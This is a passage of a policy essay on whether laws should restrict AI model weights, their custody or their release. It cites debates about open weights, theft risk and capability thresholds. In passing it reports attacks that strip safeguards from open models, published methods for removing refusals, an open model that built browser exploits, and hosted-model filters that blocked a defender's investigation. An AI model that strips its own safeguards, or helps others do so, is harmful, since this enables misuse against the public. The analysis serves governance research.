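4. The law cannot make every later holder impose an equal limit.
5. So the law must limit the model itself or its transfer.

The first four statements establish only that some copies will run without the limit. To conclude that a legal limit must follow the model, one also has to assume that a single unlimited copy could do enough harm to justify the burden of preventing it. That is plausible for a model that can help a beginner make a nerve agent, but not for one that writes slightly better spam. Even if the conclusion holds, lawmakers could either require an artifact bound or let the developer keep a dangerous model but forbid the developer to pass on the weights.

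Let p be the chance that a usable copy gets out and L the number of months before an equally capable model is freely available anyway. Let h be the extra harm per month that holders of free copies would do, despite whatever defences exist elsewhere. The expected harm of leaving the model unlimited is then roughly

p × h × L.

Critics of the argument mostly claim that one of these three numbers is small or that a law could make it small, though p is 1 for an open release.

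Hardly anyone disputes the first statement, which follows from the definition of a deployment bound. Encrypted weights are a partial exception, because a developer that holds the keys can enforce its rules on a customer's machine until someone extracts the unencrypted weights.

### Custody as part of the limit

A developer can reduce the risk of theft. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, thinks companies can protect AI systems from even the best state-backed thieves without crippling their own research. He would let many research ideas leak and concentrate on the weights, which are easier to guard because those of a leading model take up terabytes and almost nobody needs direct access to them. Even the developer's own researchers can mostly work by sending the model requests. Brundage imagines data centres whose cables carry only approved kinds of traffic, up to a daily limit,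 and where several people must agree before any weights leave.

He points out that certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, even though people all over the world rely on those keys every day. But a certificate authority can keep its most valuable keys offline most of the time, while a commercial model's weights are in use day and night on many chips.

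Brundage concedes that companies are improving their security too slowly to protect the extremely powerful systems he expects soon from state attackers. No company will accept a measure that halves the speed of its research while its competitors are only a few months behind. He therefore wants governments to pay for some of the security work and companies to share the results.

A law could make custody part of the limit by requiring the developer to show both that H(w, E) ≤ b and that its yearly chance of losing a copy is below some figure. A regulator couldn't learn much about that chance from past thefts. If five developers went ten years without a theft, that would rule out only a yearly risk above about 6% per developer, at 95% confidence. Some thefts also go unnoticed. The regulator would have to rely largely on simulated attacks by well-funded teams, which Brundage also recommends.

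Brundage aims to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. A developer that achieved this would keep its own model file from being stolen, but a rival could still build an equivalent model and publish it.

A developer under a duty of custody also couldn't publish its weights or give customers unprotected copies. Brundage's proposal is a good objection to demanding an artifact bound, but making it a legal duty would therefore limit transfer. This limit would be relatively practical, since the developer could still sell access to the model without removing the dangerous ability.

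### Whether the copy carries the danger

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that safety belongs to the model at all. They use phishing as an example. A phishing email may ask the reader to click a link before an urgent deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model is never shown, so a developer could make a model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all.

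Narayanan and Kapoor treat biological weapons in much the same way. The information is already on the internet, they argue, and the hard part is getting materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Most questions a would-be attacker asks along the way are ordinary questions about biology. They therefore want defences where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also want regulators to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. A larger group that included both of them found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automatically finding software flaws but substantial for making fake intimate images of real people.

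O'Keefe replied within months, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, so blanket statements don't help. The experiments with filtered training data support him on biology. They removed specific dangerous knowledge with little or no loss of general ability, so a developer doesn't have to choose between a model that helps with weapons and one that refuses all biology. The claim that models add little to what is already on the internet is also weaker now, because Anthropic judges that its best model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

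Tools and context affect what a model can do, which makes a stolen copy more worrying because the thief can choose the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games in one harness and 99.9% in another. The third statement requires only that the model can produce the dangerous result in some environment the new holder can set up.

Phishing is different because a limit on the model would achieve little even when the model runs in the developer's own data centre. The argument therefore applies only to capabilities dangerous and specific enough for somebody to have limited them.

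Narayanan and Kapoor find a weak point in the step to the conclusion. An email scanner stops a phishing message no matter which model, or which copy of it, wrote the message. The scanner is therefore not a deployment limit, and stealing the model doesn't get around it. If such defences were good enough everywhere, h would be close to zero and nobody would need to limit the model. They also grant that closed models have one advantage, because the company can look back through its logs for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Nobody could have done this if the users had been running the model on their own machines.

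### The four-month lead

Stealing a model might give the thief only a few months' advantage, because anyone may soon be able to download one that is equally good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

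The lead is longer in cyber capabilities, where theft may matter most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, reports that the best open model in October was six to seven months behind in this field. These comparisons also begin with models that companies have announced. A thief could take a model that is still being tested, and would then be ahead of the best open model by the normal lag plus the time until the stolen model's release.

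A few months can be plenty of time to attack software. When a company publishes a security fix, the update takes a while to reach users, and until then an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. An attacker who can do this needs to act before the update reaches users, which takes much less than four months.

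The lag is more reassuring for biological weapons, because an attacker might need most of those four months just to set up a laboratory. But if everyone will soon be able to download a model without the limit, it is hard to see why the developer should limit its own. The limit is nearly pointless unless the law also covers the open model that arrives four months later. The short lag therefore weakens the case for worrying about theft in particular and strengthens the case for a rule about release. If such a rule worked, L would also grow, because there would be no equivalent model to download, and stolen copies would then matter more.

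### Relying on later holders or on the developer

Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues for regulating how people use models, not how they develop them. He writes that a model only turns numbers into other numbers and can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. The person who misuses a general-purpose tool is normally held responsible, rather than its maker. Howard would regulate high-risk applications, secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

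He agrees that weights will spread. He says they are easy to copy and that people will get them through bribery, blackmail or hacking. He thinks a government that seriously tried to stop this would have to watch every computer and would still fail. Meanwhile, the few companies with full access to the best models would become far more powerful than everyone who had to use a restricted service.

Rules on use work well for a hospital or a bank, which has an address, a reputation and money to lose, but badly for people who hide or don't mind being caught. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b in a month. If every download went to a different person and 99.99% of them kept all the safeguards, 300 new holders a month would still remove at least one. This may be tolerable for fraud, since the police can catch some of the 300 and courts can make them compensate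 their victims. But nobody who caused an epidemic could compensate for the damage, and punishing them would not undo the deaths.

This reply doesn't answer Howard's worry about power, which doesn't depend on whether later holders behave well. A limit on transfer would leave the most capable weights with a handful of companies and whichever governments could command them. An artifact bound would avoid this if developers could build one, because they could then publish the model safely. As long as they can't, lawmakers have to weigh the risk of everyone having a dangerous model against the risk of only a few having it. Both risks have become more serious since Howard wrote, when GPT-4 was the leading model, because models have improved.

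Lawmakers could also regulate the company that trains the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that a law should apply to developers that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing, whatever the properties of each model. They show how quickly a threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading ones at programming and mathematics. The bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Such models improve when they use more computing to produce an answer, which happens after training. Regulators using such a threshold would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing that produced artificial training data.

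Because this approach covers everything the company does, it can deal with unreleased models, research secrets and disloyal employees. Banks and insurers already work under rules of this kind. But Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly address whom the law should cover. They leave open what those companies would have to do, and they say that rules about models and uses still have a role. A law could require a large developer to keep its weights secure or to test a model before publishing it. A law that covered the company but required neither would do nothing about a copy of the model in someone else's hands.

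### Nuclear material can be counted

Some obligations in nuclear law follow material from owner to owner. A country that receives American reactor fuel under an agreement for civil nuclear cooperation normally promises to keep it under international safeguards, and to ask the United States before reprocessing it or sending it to a third country. These promises also cover plutonium that a reactor produces from the fuel, which makes them a very close precedent for extending a limit on a model to models fine-tuned or distilled from it.

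The system depends on a simple sum. Inspectors compare the records of each facility with what they find there:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb, an inventory will show 8 kilograms missing, give or take measurement error. If someone copies a model, an inventory will show nothing missing, because the developer still has everything it had before. Seizing stolen plutonium also ends the danger from it, but a government that seizes a stolen hard drive can't know how many copies the thief made. Howard objects to the word "proliferation" for this reason. He notes that people who copy software usually call it installing or sharing.

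Law can try to control things that people copy, as the Atomic Energy Act does with information about nuclear weapons. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but acknowledges that the government rarely prosecutes leaks of nuclear weapons information, partly because a public trial could reveal more secrets. Someone who steals a bomb design also still needs uranium or plutonium and the equipment to shape it. A law on model weights would lack this safeguard, because a thief would need only a few computers, at least to run the model.

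Mark and Scher write that chips may be "the fissile material of the future". Chips are a better match because they are physical objects and very few companies make the best ones. A government could count them and limit how many each holder may have without knowing which models the chips run. However, a limit low enough to prevent anyone from running even one copy of a leading model would affect many small companies.

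### The July letter and Amodei's reply

If nobody can demonstrate a limit on the model itself, a law that requires one would ban open weights. This is a serious objection, since the best published safeguard has withstood an attack that used only about 0.055% of the pretraining compute. The ban would cover more of the useful models every year, though not weak models that a developer can show are incapable of the harm in question, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

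The industry had a version of this dispute in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, according to Lichtenberg (2026). PPC Land counted 77 three days later, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 by August 2. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

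The signatories accept most of the premises. They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that open models let a small business or university use advanced AI without depending on one supplier, and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect. They also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that more people can find and fix flaws in a model anyone can inspect.

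Many of the signatories make money when others run open models, including the companies that sell chips and those that rent them out. They may still be right about the benefits, but the letter contains no plan for a model that would help people kill thousands. The signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would come too late if the model's weights had already spread.

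Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on July 27 in a post for Anthropic. He denied ever having called for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would be useless against terrorists and hackers, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter control of chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

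Amodei disagreed with the signatories about defence. He fears that in biology a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions. His company sells closed models and would gain if regulators stopped strong open ones, but he proposes the same tests for its own products.

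Amodei and the signatories are closer than the quarrel suggested, since both reject a ban on the whole category. They differ over individual models that fail the tests. Amodei doesn't spell out what should happen when a model fails, but a mandatory test would be of little use if the developer could publish the model anyway. The same test would be much harder to pass for a company that wants to publish the weights, because it would have to remove the ability from the model or give up the release, while a company that hosts its model could add filters and try again.

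A week before the letter, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had given supporters of open weights their best example. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked much of the company's investigation, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open model. Fortune (2026) later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Using GLM-5.2, the company worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents in hours, a job that would usually take days. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

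This is good evidence that filters on hosted models can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence that everybody needs the weights. A developer could have given Hugging Face an account with fewer filters, as Anthropic does for vetted customers, or an encrypted copy of the model to run on its own machines. The encrypted copy would also have kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside Hugging Face, though somebody would have had to arrange it before the attack.

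OpenAI says that its own models, which weren't open, carried out the intrusion during a test. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. GLM 5.3, which wrote the Firefox attacks, is a later version of the model that helped Hugging Face. Tools that help defenders read attack code can also help attackers write it, so whether they help defenders or attackers more may depend on who gets them first and how quickly everyone else installs updates.

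### Free speech

In the United States, a developer could challenge a limit on release under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model but not the weights.

Mark and Scher rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program without a government licence. The courts treated his source code as speech because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher see weights as more like object code, since nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one. But *Bernstein* is not binding, and later courts have held that code can be both functional and expressive. A developer could answer that the whole function of a language model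 is to produce language, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people write with one.

Even if weights did count as speech, they expect courts to accept a requirement for approval before release if developers get fair procedures. Their reasoning seems sound, though no court has tested it on weights, and Scher also helped write a proposed treaty against superintelligence. Congress would have to pass a new law, because an agency could not claim such a large power under an existing one. They also worry that agencies make rules too slowly for AI.

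The same analysis makes it harder to limit knowledge about a model. A researcher who publishes a method for removing refusals is explaining an algorithm to other people. To suppress the paper, the government would probably have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. So a law might stop a company from publishing dangerous weights but not stop others from explaining how to remove the safeguards from weights that are already public.

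### Rules between a ban and no limit

The least intrusive compromise is a capability threshold, which would let developers publish any model that stays below a stated level of danger even after a determined attempt to modify it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, eventually, some weights available only to verified users. It also recommends better defences elsewhere, such as more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A regulator could raise the threshold as those defences improve. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly recommends basing rules on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than openness alone.

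The regulator would have to choose between a fixed threshold and one that moves with the models already available. Considering marginal risk supports a moving threshold, since a release adds little danger if people can already download an equivalent model. But the series of small steps that Wallace and colleagues describe could then lead to open models that exceed any given level of danger. A fixed threshold avoids this, but it would sometimes block a release that would have made no difference.

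If a regulator had to approve a model at release, it would decide at the last moment when one known party still controls every copy. Users lose three months of benefits if the regulator wrongly delays a harmless release for that long, but nobody can correct the mistake of approving a dangerous one.

Mark and Scher compare such approval to the certification of aircraft. The American aviation regulator approves a design, and the manufacturer may then build many aircraft from it. Examiners of a model would have to test the worst version that someone could produce with a stated budget, because nobody will ask them before modifying a downloaded model. Approval also would not prevent theft. A developer could keep a model that failed the test for its own use, and a spy could then steal it.

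A legal limit would also have to apply in more than one country. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, which threaten China as well. Without such cooperation, an American rule would only delay access to a model until a foreign developer released a similar one. The delay could still allow time to patch software, but it would help less against slower dangers.

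A third possibility is to allow dangerous models only in deployments that the developer is legally required to guard. The developer would need filters and monitoring that keep the model below b for its users, and security that rises with the model's capabilities. On-premises customers would get encrypted copies. This rule fits the companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate, since those companies can afford it and a regulator can inspect them. It also would not require an artifact bound that nobody can build. But it would leave powerful models in few hands, as Howard fears, and it would fail completely if a state stole the weights and passed them on.

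Lawmakers could combine the three rules. Models below the threshold could be distributed freely, while the developer of a model above it would have to either keep custody of the weights or convince a regulator that the released version can't cause the harm. Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens when a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous model, since guarding the weights would then achieve little. The EU's code of practice already makes an exception for models weaker than the best open ones. Filters on a hosted service would still be worth keeping, because they are fairly cheap to run and stop people who try only the most popular chatbot.
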